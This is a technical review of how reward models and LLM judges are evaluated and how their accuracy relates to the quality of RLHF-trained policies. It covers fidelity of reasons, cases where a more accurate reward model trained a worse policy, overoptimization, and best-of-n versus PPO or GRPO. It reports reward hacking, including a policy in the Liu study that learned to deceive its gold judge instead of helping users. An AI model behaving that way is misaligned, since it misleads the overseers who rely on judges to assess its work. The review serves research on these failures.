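Lai and colleagues call their comparison of Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B controlled. The training setup was the same, but the judges differ in much more than their reasons. RRM-32B is more than twice as large and comes from an older Qwen model that DeepSeek retrained on the outputs of its reasoning model, R1. RRM-32B's developers then trained it on correct verdicts alone. Qwen3-14B and the other five judges belong to the same generation of models as the policy. So the only judge from a different lineage produced the worst policy, as Malik and colleagues' PPO results would predict.

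RRM-32B has trained other policies successfully. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), the paper that introduced it, used it to train a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with GRPO, and the policy's scores on two sets of difficult questions rose steadily. In a DPO experiment, Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.4 on Arena-Hard after training on labels from RRM-32B, compared with 51.9 using labels from GPT-4o. Both policies are close relatives of RRM-32B, so these results are also consistent with the lineage explanation.

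How verdicts are turned into rewards may also matter. In the GRPO experiment, the judge compared the policy's answers with one another, not with a fixed answer. A trick that fools the judge gives no answer an advantage once they all use it, but it would keep winning against a fixed answer.

The two trained versions of Qwen3-8B make a better comparison than the headline pair. They share a starting model, training data and algorithm, and their accuracies differ by at most 0.6 points on all three benchmarks. The R-Align version gave wrong reasons less often (34.6% against 44.6% on HelpSteer3), and its policy averaged 59.7 against 57.6. The policy gap was similar for the 14-billion-parameter versions, at 2.3 points, but there the R-Align judge was also 4 points more accurate on RewardBench 2. The paper reports no repeated runs, but policies from apparently identical setups differed by about a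 point in Malik and colleagues' experiments, so a gap of 2 points at both sizes is probably real.

The best policy outscored the untrained one on only three tests, all of conversation and open-ended requests, which a language model normally grades. Its Arena-Hard score, for example, rose from 26.5 to 60.2. Its scores on the other five tests, in mathematics, science, code and instruction following, fell slightly.

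Like most teams that run validation studies, Lai and colleagues have a stake in the result, because they propose both a benchmark that measures fidelity and a training method based on the same idea. Two of their seven judges were trained to maximize something very close to fidelity, so their high fidelity is unsurprising, but that training did not guarantee that they would produce better policies.

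Training policies with two more judges could have helped separate the explanations. The paper measures the fidelity of RM-R1-Qwen-32B and RM-R1-DS-32B but reports no policies trained with them. They are the same size, and RM-R1-DS-32B is based on a DeepSeek model like the one used for RRM-32B. On HelpSteer3, fidelity is 50.4% for RM-R1-Qwen-32B and 36.1% for RM-R1-DS-32B. If fidelity is what matters, RM-R1-Qwen-32B should train one of the best policies and RM-R1-DS-32B one of the worst.

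### Gemini wrote the reasons and graded them

Gemini 3 Pro supplied the reference explanations as well as the grades. For HelpSteer3, it merged the comments of three human experts into one explanation. For the other two benchmarks, which have only labels, it was given the correct verdict and wrote a justification for it.

That is a problem for the PPE votes, which often depend on one user's taste. When the answers don't differ in substance, the instructions tell Gemini to justify the label by tone, brevity or formatting. The reference reason can then be an answer's use of bullet points, and a judge that found no real difference and guessed the label correctly would count as having the wrong reason.

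By its own standard, Gemini also had the lowest rate of wrong reasons among the paper's 20 judges on every benchmark, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3 and under 2% on the others. Lai and colleagues respond to the worry that several reasons may be valid by noting that other strong models also have low rates. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had 11.7% on HelpSteer3 when it reasoned before answering. This is a fair point, since a competitor's model would not do so well if the standard were peculiar to Gemini. But strong language models may still explain preferences in similar ways that differ from people's.

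The human check of Gemini's grading covered only 53 HelpSteer3 items, all with correct verdicts from Qwen3-14B. People graded Qwen3-14B's explanations using the same references as Gemini. Gemini's F1 score against the human grades was 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. A grader that accepted every explanation would score 0.75 if people accepted 60% of them, as Gemini did on the full benchmark. The check supports Gemini's ability to compare two explanations, but it didn't test whether the references were right or include any explanations by RRM-32B.

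RRM-32B needed checking most because it reasons at length before its verdict and may explain little afterwards. In one sample output printed by its developers, a single sentence of explanation follows the reasoning. Lai and colleagues don't say whether Gemini graded the reasoning too. If it graded only the final text, some of the 59.0% may reflect short explanations rather than bad judgement.

In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) object in general to comparing explanations with a reference, because an explanation can differ from the reference and still be valid, or resemble it but rest on false claims. They propose checking whether the explanation's claims are true, cover the important issues and support the verdict. They trained no policies, so it is unknown whether their alternative predicts training results any better.

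### Independent evidence

Nobody has yet repeated the correlation between fidelity and policy quality with a new set of judges. The closest support comes from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a similar study that Alibaba's Qwen team published in the same month. The team kept closer to what people had written. They had GPT-5 split the experts' HelpSteer3 comments into separate points, about four per item, and measured how many of these points appeared among a judge's five main reasons. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini recovered only about half as many of the human points. A different grading model gave almost identical scores (r² = 0.98), so this kind of matching doesn't seem to depend much on the grader.

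Wang and colleagues also trained one policy with a judge rewarded for verdicts alone and another with a judge rewarded for verdicts and reasons. The second policy scored higher on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts (69.1 against 62.0) and slightly higher on its hard prompts (21.2 against 19.1, with overlapping error margins). But the second judge was also more accurate, by 2 points on RM-Bench and 6 on JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, so this comparison can't separate the effect of better reasons from that of better verdicts.

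Their results also cast doubt on references written by a language model. They found that even the best models recovered only about 40% of the human points, and they take this as a sign that such models can't yet replace people here. Lai and colleagues' test is different because a judge only has to name the decisive factors, but people wrote no reasons for two of their three benchmarks.

There is better support for the claim that training a judge only on verdicts can make its reasons worse. Wang and colleagues found that this training lowered the share of human points the judge recovered, from 25% to 21%. In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured spurious correctness using references from a different model, Qwen3.7-Max. Training on verdicts alone raised it from 10.8% to 22.5%, while accuracy barely changed (74.5% to 75.1%). They trained policies with other judges but not with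 this one, so their results don't show whether its worse reasons would lead to a worse policy.

Fidelity also can't replace accuracy for most reward models, because they output only a score and give no reasons to grade. It's also unclear whether judges that explain themselves are better for training, since Raychev and colleagues found that judges that reasoned before judging were more accurate but usually trained worse policies.

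## More accurate reward models that trained worse policies

The two judges that Lai and colleagues compared were equally accurate, but only one trained a good policy. In two other studies, the more accurate reward model trained the worse policy. The first, from October 2024, used very small language models and is now mainly of historical interest. The second, from October 2026, compared judges of creative writing and is much more careful. But its ranking of the policies comes from a gold judge built the same way as the winning reward models, and the policies differed little under another judge.

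### Small question-answering models

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained three T5 language models, with about 60 to 770 million parameters, to answer ambiguous factual questions from supplied passages. The task, data and settings came from *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), which had paid people to mark three kinds of flaw in answers: irrelevant text, unsupported claims and missing information. A separate reward model detects each flaw. All three are built on Longformer, a small language model for long texts.

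Chen and colleagues trained reward models for different numbers of steps so that their accuracy would vary. They then used these models to train policies with PPO, and scored the policies' answers with three more reward models, each for a different kind of flaw.

| Task | Training steps | Reward model accuracy (%) | Judge's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2–2,852 | 49–69 | 69.6 |
| Factuality | 2–1,256 | 64–77 | 77.8 |
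| Completeness | 30–5,730 | 44–70 | 70.9 |

For every task and policy size, a moderately accurate reward model trained the best policy. The paper plots these results in three dimensions but doesn't list the policies' scores, so it is hard to tell how much worse the most accurate reward models did.

Chen and colleagues propose that highly accurate reward models cause overfitting, while moderately accurate ones give feedback that suits the task better. As evidence, they compare the most accurate reward model with the one that trained the best policy. With the smallest policy, the less accurate reward model gave higher rewards for relevance and factuality but lower rewards for completeness. It kept the policy closer to its starting point for relevance and let it move further for factuality and completeness. Chen and colleagues interpret each pattern as helpful for that task, so almost any result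 would have fitted their explanation. Rewards also varied more under the less accurate reward model in two of the three tasks, which would fit the finding by Razin and colleagues that low reward variance slows training.

The paper calls its judges independent, but their accuracies exactly match those that Wu and colleagues published for their Longformer reward models. The judges are therefore the same type of model as the reward models being tested, and were trained on the same dataset. They may even be the most accurate of the tested models, since dropping the decimals from their accuracies gives the top of each range in the table.

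This similarity to the judge should have favoured the most accurate reward models, because training on a judge's score is the surest way to raise it. If a reward model and the judge are nearly the same, the policy can't have done worse by exploiting errors that the judge would notice. Slow training or chance is a more likely explanation.

Chance could easily produce this result. The paper lists one random seed, and it compares a single most accurate reward model with all the others. If each task had ten reward models that were equally good at training policies, the most accurate one would come first one time in ten, and some less accurate model would beat it in all nine combinations of task and policy about 39% of the time.

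A high score from one of these judges doesn't mean the answer is good, either. When Wu and colleagues left out the factuality reward, the share of text that the relevance model accepted rose from 52% to 72%, but the share of sentences that the factuality model accepted fell from 83% to 64%. When they left out the relevance reward, the completeness score nearly tripled because the policy copied long stretches of the passages. Wu and colleagues also had people mark the errors in 200 test answers, which Chen and colleagues did not do.

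### Judges of creative writing

Raychev and colleagues studied short stories, which no program can mark right or wrong. They used data from *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025). *LitBench* pairs stories that Reddit users wrote for the same prompt and counts the one with more upvotes as better. Raychev and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 of these pairs, and its choices matched the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. They used this model as the gold judge to label about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, then trained smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the labelled pairs.

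There were two kinds of judge at each model size. The direct-answer judge gave only a verdict and was trained to imitate the gold judge's verdicts. The reasoning judge wrote out its reasoning before its verdict and was trained through GRPO, with a reward for each correct verdict. On the held-out pairs, the reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge more often than the direct-answer judge did at every size. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%.

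The researchers then used each judge to train Qwen3 policies by online DPO. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders. The policy learned only from pairs on which the two verdicts agreed. Every ten steps, the researchers saved some of the policy's stories. The gold judge compared these with stories from other runs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings. The table shows the lead of the direct-answer judge's policy, measured by highest rating and by the average of the five highest ratings.

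| Policy size (billions) | Judge size (billions) | Lead at peak | 95% interval | Lead on top-five average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | −35 | −134 to 49 | −19 |
| 1.7 | 4 | 113 | 43 to 176 | 94 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 41 | −32 to 104 | 24 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 145 | 104 to 239 | 159 |
| 4 | 4 | 135 | 49 to 241 | 141 |
| 4 | 8 | 41 | −67 to 143 | 25 |
| 4 | 14 | 269 | 128 to 488 | 193 |
| 8 | 4 | 302 | 158 to 573 | 243 |

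The direct-answer judges trained the higher-rated policy in seven of the eight settings. At the peak, their policies led by an average of 126 points, enough to win about 67% of comparisons.

Five of the eight intervals exclude zero. The intervals reflect only chance in the gold judge's comparisons, not how much a policy would change if the same training were repeated. The eight settings also contain only five distinct pairs of judges, because four settings use the same 4-billion-parameter pair.

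The test otherwise favoured accuracy. The gold judge both supplied the labels and rated the policies, so a disagreement about what makes a good story can't explain the reversal. The accuracy test and the policy ratings also used the same 1,000 prompts, which rules out the prompt mismatch that *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* blamed for the weak results of RewardBench 2. But people wrote the stories in the accuracy test, while the policies wrote those in training.

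### Decline during training

For 4-billion-parameter policies trained with judges of the same size, the gold judge's ratings peaked at 961 with the direct-answer judge and 803 with the reasoning judge. This gap differs from the 135 in the table because these ratings come from a comparison with fewer policies. The policy trained with the reasoning judge was overoptimized, at least by the gold judge's standard. Its gold rating peaked at about step 320 and had fallen to 501 by step 460, while its rating from the reasoning judge rose from 1808 to 1972.

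The same pattern holds on average. Policies trained with reasoning judges lost 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained with direct-answer judges. Larger policies also peaked earlier with the reasoning judge. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130, while the two smallest peaked near the end of the run. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but didn't test this.

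Single ratings are noisy, so each run's highest rating partly reflects luck. The rating of one policy, whose reasoning judge was untrained, rose from 414 to 542 in ten steps, as much as the average lead in the table. The top-five averages are more reliable, and they are higher for the direct-answer judges in the same seven settings, by 107 points on average.

### An earlier checkpoint that trained a better policy

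Raychev and colleagues also saved the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at seven points in its own training and trained a policy with each version.

| Judge's training steps | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 59.7 | 61.5 | 64.5 | 68.7 | 71.5 | 79.2 | 82.3 |

The judge saved at step 250 trained a better policy than the judge saved at step 300, which was more accurate. This comparison is in some ways cleaner than the main one, because the two judges have the same size, format and training method. But the paper shows only curves fitted to the ratings, not the ratings themselves, and it reports no repeated runs.

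Chen and colleagues found a similar result, and their less accurate reward models had also had less training. In both studies, the last part of a reward model's training raised its accuracy on fixed answers but didn't improve the policy. The judge may have been learning details of the training stories that don't apply to the policy's stories. Raychev and colleagues also suggest that rewarding only the verdict may teach a judge reasoning that works on familiar stories but fails on new ones. Wang and colleagues similarly found that such training can make a judge's reasons worse, but neither study tested whether this explains the worse policies.

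### How fewer errors can do more damage

Reward variance can't explain the reversal among the story judges, because DPO uses only the verdict and not the size of any score. Raychev and colleagues show mathematically how the kind of error could matter instead. Take two stories, and let Δ measure how far training has shifted the policy toward the one that the gold judge prefers:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

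Here y⁺ is the preferred story and y⁻ the other one. With a correct verdict, the DPO loss is log(1 + e^(−βΔ)). With a wrong verdict, it is log(1 + e^(βΔ)). The gradients of the two losses differ by

$$\nabla \ell_{\text{wrong}} - \nabla \ell_{\text{right}} = \beta \, \nabla \Delta$$

The damage from a wrong verdict therefore depends on ∇Δ, the change in the policy's weights that most favours the better story. This change differs from pair to pair, so unrelated errors mostly cancel, while errors with a shared cause, such as a preference for one kind of opening, add up. For example, a judge that makes 200 unrelated errors of equal size would shift the policy about 14 times as far as one error would (the square root of 200). A second judge that makes only 100 errors, all in the same direction, would shift it 100 times as far as one error, doing about seven times as much damage as the first judge.

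The two kinds of judge may also have trained their policies on different pairs, since each dropped the pairs on which its own verdicts conflicted. Raychev and colleagues tried to make the reasoning judges more consistent by giving them a bonus for judging a pair correctly in both orders, but GRPO's rescaling of the rewards almost completely cancelled the bonus.

Measuring each judge's accuracy on the policies' own stories would show whether the reasoning judges became less reliable during training. Raychev and colleagues tried to reconstruct that accuracy from their records, but they couldn't match verdicts to individual stories with certainty, so they don't rely on the result.

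### The gold judge resembles the winners

The reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning and the direct-answer judges by imitation, so either the reasoning or the training method could explain why the reasoning judges trained worse policies. Raychev and colleagues did train one reasoning judge by imitation, using a larger model's written reasoning, but it reached only 64.7% accuracy and they report no policy trained with it. Fein and colleagues likewise found that imitating another model's reasoning lowered a story judge's accuracy from 78% to 72%.

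The gold judge is a direct-answer Qwen3 model that learned by imitation, so it shares its format and training method with the judges that trained the higher-rated policies. They may also share quirks when judging unfamiliar, machine-written stories. If so, the ratings would partly measure how closely each policy's judge resembles the gold judge.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran almost the reverse of this experiment. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict the scores of a gold judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before it scores an answer. They then used the smaller judges to train policies with GRPO and had the gold judge rate the results. In the table, agreement of 100 would mean a judge always gives the same score as the gold judge.

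| Judge | How it learned | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' final rating from gold judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct, given written criteria | Imitating scores | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning | Imitating gold judge's reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 89.3 | High |
| 14B, direct | Imitating scores | 87.8 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning | Reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning | Imitating gold judge's reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 85.9 | High |
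| 4B, reasoning | Reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Low |

Agreement on fixed answers again predicted policy ratings poorly. The judge with the highest agreement trained policies that received low ratings, while a much smaller judge with lower agreement trained highly rated ones. But this time the successful judges were the ones that reasoned.

In both studies, the judges that trained the highest-rated policies had learned to imitate how their gold judge works, either answering directly or reasoning first. The reasoning judges trained only by reinforcement learning produced lower-rated policies. Either such training produces judges that are easy to exploit, or the gold judges favoured policies trained by models like themselves. These experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations, but rating the story policies with a gold judge that reasons would help.

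A high rating also didn't guarantee a good policy. When Liu and colleagues read the answers of one top-rated policy, they found that it had learned to deceive the gold judge instead of helping the user. Bias shared by a reward model and the judge that rates its policy is a general problem for validation studies.

### Little difference according to another judge

Raychev and colleagues checked their ranking with another language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct. They used the 4-billion-parameter policies trained with the 4- and 14-billion-parameter judges, each at its highest gold rating. For each judge size, the Qwen model compared two stories for each of 40 prompts, one from the direct-answer judge's policy and one from the reasoning judge's policy. The criteria were prompt-following, coherence, specificity, originality and writing quality.

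| Judges that trained the policies | Wins for direct-answer judge's policy | 95% interval | Win rate implied by gold ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 17 of 40 (42.5%) | 28.5–57.8% | 69% |
| 14B | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 47.0–75.8% | 82% |
| Both | 42 of 80 (52.5%) | 41.7–63.1% | 76% |

Raychev and colleagues call this inconclusive, which is fair on the question of which policy is better. But it is evidence against a lead as large as the gold judge found. The leads in the gold ratings, 135 and 269 points, imply about 60 wins out of 80, while the new judge gave only 42. Part of the gap may be due to chance, since the gold ratings are uncertain. The rest suggests that much of the direct-answer judges' advantage depends on which judge rates the stories.

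The new judge isn't a very good check either, because it is another direct-answer Qwen3 model, used different criteria, and compared each pair in only one order.

People might not prefer the machine-written stories that the gold judge scores highly. Fein and colleagues trained a similar judge that agreed with Reddit votes on 78% of pairs of human-written stories. They then used it to select the best and worst of many stories by GPT models for each of 40 prompts. People preferred the story it rated best 57% of the time and the one it rated worst 41% of the time, a small difference for stories at opposite ends of its ranking.

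The highly rated stories were also repetitive. With 4-billion-parameter judges and policies, 94% of the stories that the direct-answer judge's policy produced at its peak began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time can't detect this repetition, but someone who used the policy regularly would notice it. Raychev and colleagues didn't have people evaluate the stories. Even 80 human comparisons would be enough to distinguish a 76% preference from an even split.

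### How much a reversal can prove

A confirmed reversal would disprove the assumption that the more accurate of two reward models always trains the better policy, but it wouldn't show that accuracy is harmful or useless. Accuracy was a fairly good predictor overall in the PPO experiments by Wen and colleagues, yet the more accurate of two proxies trained the worse policy about 27% of the time. Anyone who compares enough pairs will therefore find some reversals. Seven of the eight comparisons among the story judges were reversals, which is more than that rate would produce, but those seven repeat the same difference between judges at several sizes.

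Other results from Raychev and colleagues support accuracy as a rough guide to policy quality. Training the 4-billion-parameter direct-answer judge made it much more accurate, and its policy's peak rating rose from 476 to 961. Training the reasoning judge raised its policy's peak from 542 to 803. Larger judges usually trained better policies too. Based on a line fitted to the 16 runs, the estimated gain from doubling a judge's size is 116 to 136 points, slightly more than the average gain from using a direct-answer judge instead of a reasoning one.

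Accuracy therefore seems useful for rejecting a reward model that has barely learned the task, but much less useful for choosing between different kinds of reward model or between the last few checkpoints of one. A developer who has saved those checkpoints could briefly train a policy with each, but some of these policies declined only after hundreds of steps, and a short trial would miss that.

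## Whether best-of-n results predict reinforcement learning results

Best-of-n selection is the easiest way to test a reward model in use, because it doesn't require training a policy. If the reward model that selects the best answers also trained the best policy, developers could skip most trial training runs. In the studies that ran both methods, the two resulting rankings of reward models sometimes agree closely and sometimes hardly at all. Some disagreement is expected, because training depends on properties of a reward model that selection doesn't test.

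### The size of the scores

Suppose a policy gives three answers to a prompt equally often, with true qualities of 0, 0.5 and 1. Reward model A scores them 0, 0.5 and 1, while reward model B scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. Both rank the answers correctly, so best-of-n gives the same result with either. With four samples, it returns the best answer 65 times out of 81, the middle one 15 times and the worst one once, for an expected quality of 0.90.

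Training with a KL penalty can give very different results. The policy with the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence has a known form, which Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, use to predict the results of training:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.05, if A scores an answer 0.5 higher than the next one, that answer becomes about 22,000 times as probable as the next. If B scores it only 0.01 higher, it becomes 1.22 times as probable.

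| | Worst answer | Middle answer | Best answer | Expected quality | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Best-of-4 with A or B | 1% | 19% | 80% | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Fully trained with A | 0% | under 0.01% | over 99.99% | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Fully trained with B | 27% | 33% | 40% | 0.57 | 0.01 |

B ranks these answers in the same order as A, but its scores are too close together to change the policy much under this penalty. Lowering β to 0.001 would give B exactly the policy that A produces at 0.05. According to the variance theorem of Razin and colleagues, B would also train the policy slowly.

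GRPO removes this difference by rescaling the rewards for each prompt, whereas PPO with a KL penalty in the reward keeps the original scale, as Hamidieh and colleagues note. After rescaling, A and B both give scores of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Even without rescaling, the overall scale probably matters little when there is no KL penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* points out that Adam, the usual optimizer, is insensitive to the scale of the loss.

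Rescaling doesn't change the relative gaps between scores, though. Suppose reward model C scores the three answers 0, 0.98 and 1. Best-of-4 still gives 0.90. After rescaling, the middle answer scores 0.69 and the best one 0.73, so GRPO at first raises the probability of both at almost the same rate, although the best answer is twice as good. GRPO can separate them later, once the worst answer is rare and the scores are much less spread out.

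### The answers below the top

Best-of-n also doesn't measure how a reward model ranks the attempts below its first choice. For example, if eight of 32 attempts at a problem are correct, one reward model might rank all eight at the top, while another ranks one correct attempt first and scatters the other seven at random among the failures. Both succeed at best-of-32, but a correct attempt outscores a failed one 100% of the time with the first reward model and 56% of the time with the second. This difference can affect reinforcement learning because a policy gradient algorithm uses all 32 scores.

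In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) found a similar discrepancy in software engineering. Their reward models read the full record of a coding agent's attempt to fix a bug and estimate the probability that the fix works. When used for selection, two early versions raised the share of solved tasks by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When used as the reward in reinforcement learning, one improved the policy smoothly, while the other made training unstable and eventually caused it to collapse.

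The reward model that trained well had an area under the ROC curve 0.095 higher, meaning it more reliably scored working fixes above failed ones. It was also about three times better calibrated, so a score of 0.9 came closer to meaning a 90% chance of success. Shum and colleagues consider both properties critical for training. Comparing two reward models can't show which property mattered more, but poor ranking seems the more likely cause of the other model's worse results. They trained the policy with GSPO, which, like GRPO, compares attempts at the same task with one another, so a tendency to overrate every attempt equally would have cancelled out.

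Their ranking measure isn't ideal for this purpose either. They computed the area under the curve over all tasks together, so a reward model can increase that area by giving high scores to attempts at easy tasks, without distinguishing good attempts at a task from bad ones.

A related result suggests that best-of-n results stop improving before the reward model does. When Shum and colleagues gave a reward model more training data, its best-of-n results improved up to about 25,000 examples and then gained little. The gap between its scores for working and failed fixes kept growing up to 100,000 examples. They didn't train a policy with each version, so we don't know how much the wider gap would have helped.

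### How far each method moves the policy

Selection can only make an answer so much more probable. Let q be the share of the policy's answers that score lower than answer y. For best-of-n to return y, one of the n samples must be y and the other n − 1 must score lower, so selection multiplies the probability of y by about

$$n\,q^{\,n-1} \le n$$

Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected answers gives the KL divergence from the starting policy:

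$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The two sides are equal if the policy almost never writes the same answer twice. With only a few possible answers, the divergence is smaller than the formula's limit, as in the example above, where the divergence is 0.56 nats and the limit is 0.64. The limit is 1.8 nats for n = 16, 2.5 for n = 32 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. When n is large, doubling it adds only about 0.7 nats.

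Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-16 can. Suppose the policy writes a certain worthless answer once in a million times, and the reward model rates that answer above all others. Best-of-16 would return it at most 16 times in a million, so even a large test would probably miss it. Training could teach the policy to give that answer every time, which is a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the original policy. Best-of-n would need about 2.7 million samples per prompt to reach the same divergence.

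It would be convenient if the KL divergence also showed how much optimization each method had done. A 1.8-nat training run would then be equivalent to best-of-16. In October 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* showed that this doesn't work. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used GPT-3 models, with proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6 billion. They trained policies with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and ran best-of-n with the same proxies. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that different curves described the gain in gold reward:

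$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In these formulas, α describes the initial gain and β describes how strongly overoptimization reduces it. (This β is unrelated to the KL penalty, and each method has its own α and β.) Gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The best-of-n formula, chosen from data up to n = 1,000, still fit when the experiment was extended to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

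Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, while reinforcement learning builds each step on the last, so without a penalty its divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence may also be unrelated to the reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimized. The limit on best-of-n still shows which answers best-of-n can't make common, but a PPO run that has moved 1.8 nats has probably gained less gold reward than best-of-16 would.

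The two methods looked more alike on a plot of gold reward against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two rewards but reached a higher peak in gold reward. Proxies trained on more data did better under both methods. In this experiment, best-of-n was a reasonable guide to which reward models would work well in reinforcement learning. But public reward models differ in many more ways than these proxies, which were all of the same type, learned from the same gold model, and varied mainly in size and amount of training data.

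### Lessons that carry over between prompts

When best-of-n selects a bad answer, the mistake affects only that prompt. In training, a behavior that earns reward on some prompts can spread to the rest, like the opening line that one of the story-writing policies kept repeating. Best-of-n selection from the starting policy couldn't have produced that repetition unless the line was already common in that policy's outputs.

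In the software engineering experiment, the damage also extended beyond the main benchmark. Shum and colleagues tested their policies on four other sets of tasks. On all four, a policy trained with a reward model that was comparable at best-of-n but poorly calibrated scored well below a policy trained with their final reward model. On Terminal Bench, which tests command-line work and not just bug fixing, it scored 15.0, compared with 31.3 for the other policy.

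Shared weights can also make policies more alike than their reward models. Hamidieh and colleagues used GRPO to train 20 copies of a small Qwen model, rewarding each for a different measurable property of text, such as readability or formality. They compared how much each policy had changed the probabilities of the same answers. These changes varied along only about half as many independent directions as the rewards did. If larger models behave similarly, this could partly explain why the results of the four reward models that Ivison and colleagues tested differed much less after PPO than at best-of-16.

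Reinforcement learning can also magnify the differences between reward models. In *Personalized RewardBench*, the starting policy scored 13.6 out of 100, and best-of-16 sampling with each of the six reward models raised this to between 17.9 and 22.6. After PPO without a KL penalty, the scores ranged from 7.7 to 33.3, and two of the six policies scored lower than the starting policy.

### Studies that ran both methods

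Three studies published both best-of-16 and PPO results for the same reward models, so the rankings can be compared directly. In the table, the loss is the gap, in points out of 100, between the best trained policy and the one trained with the chosen reward model. The correlations and losses are calculated from the published scores.

| Reward models | Number | Spearman correlation, best-of-16 and PPO | Loss from choosing by best-of-16 | Average loss from choosing at random |
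|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues, all | 17 | 0.13 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| Same study, starting model and data match the policy | 12 | 0.54 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Same study, matching and without flipped labels | 9 | 0.00 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Ivison and colleagues | 4 | 0.40 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | 6 | 0.94 | 0.0 | 14.3 |

Across all 17 reward models, the lineage effect makes best-of-16 results a poor predictor of reinforcement learning results. The top three reward models at best-of-16 were all built on Llama Instruct. A developer who trained a policy with each of them and kept the best would still have ended up 4.3 points below the best available policy. Also trying the fourth-ranked reward model, which was built on the policy's own starting model, would have reduced the gap to 0.3 points.

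Among the 12 matching reward models, best-of-16 correctly put the two worst at the bottom. It ranked the third reward model trained on flipped labels (49.8) above a sound one (48.0), but after PPO, the policy trained with the sound one was 3.8 points better. The zero correlation among the remaining nine is only weak evidence against best-of-16, since their policies differed by little more than repeated runs would.

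In *Personalized RewardBench*, the best-of-16 and reinforcement learning rankings have a correlation of 0.94 and differ only in the order of two neighbours. But the comparison covers only six reward models, and the same language model graded both sets of answers to the same prompts. The best-of-16 results also did not show that two of the reward models would do harm in reinforcement learning.

The other studies that used both methods offer less direct and mixed evidence. Wen and colleagues compared each method's outcomes with accuracy, but not with each other. The drift that Kim and colleagues measured through best-of-n predicted PPO results well in mathematics. However, the reward models in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* performed about equally well with best-of-n but very differently with PPO.

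Some of the newest comparisons test whether reinforcement learning or best-of-n gives better results with a single reward. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), on image generators, cites one study in which the advantage of reinforcement learning shrinks or reverses when best-of-n uses many samples. It cites another in which one image from a model trained with reinforcement learning was as good as or better than the best of many samples. Neither result shows whether the two methods would rank several reward models in the same order.

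### When best-of-n is a fair screen

Best-of-n is good at identifying reward models that don't work. A reward model that picks bad answers from the starting policy is unlikely to train a good policy. In experiments by Malik and colleagues, the two reward models with by far the lowest best-of-16 scores also trained the two worst policies. A high best-of-n score is much less informative about how good the trained policy will be.

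Best-of-n is most reliable for choosing among working reward models when they share the policy's lineage and were trained on similar prompts. The samples should come from the policy the developer plans to train, on the prompts planned for training. Best-of-n is also more reliable when the training will be mild. Offline DPO of the kind used in the Arena experiment is close to best-of-16, while long PPO runs with a weak penalty are much further from it.

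Testing a reward model at several values of n gives more information than testing it at one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, warns that a larger n can make reward hacking worse, but this is useful when testing a reward model. Shum and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than 5,000 examples could select worse fixes as the number of candidates grew, while those trained on more than 20,000 generally improved. If the selected answers get worse as n rises from 16 to 1,000, the reward model overrates answers that the starting policy can already write, and training is likely to produce them too.

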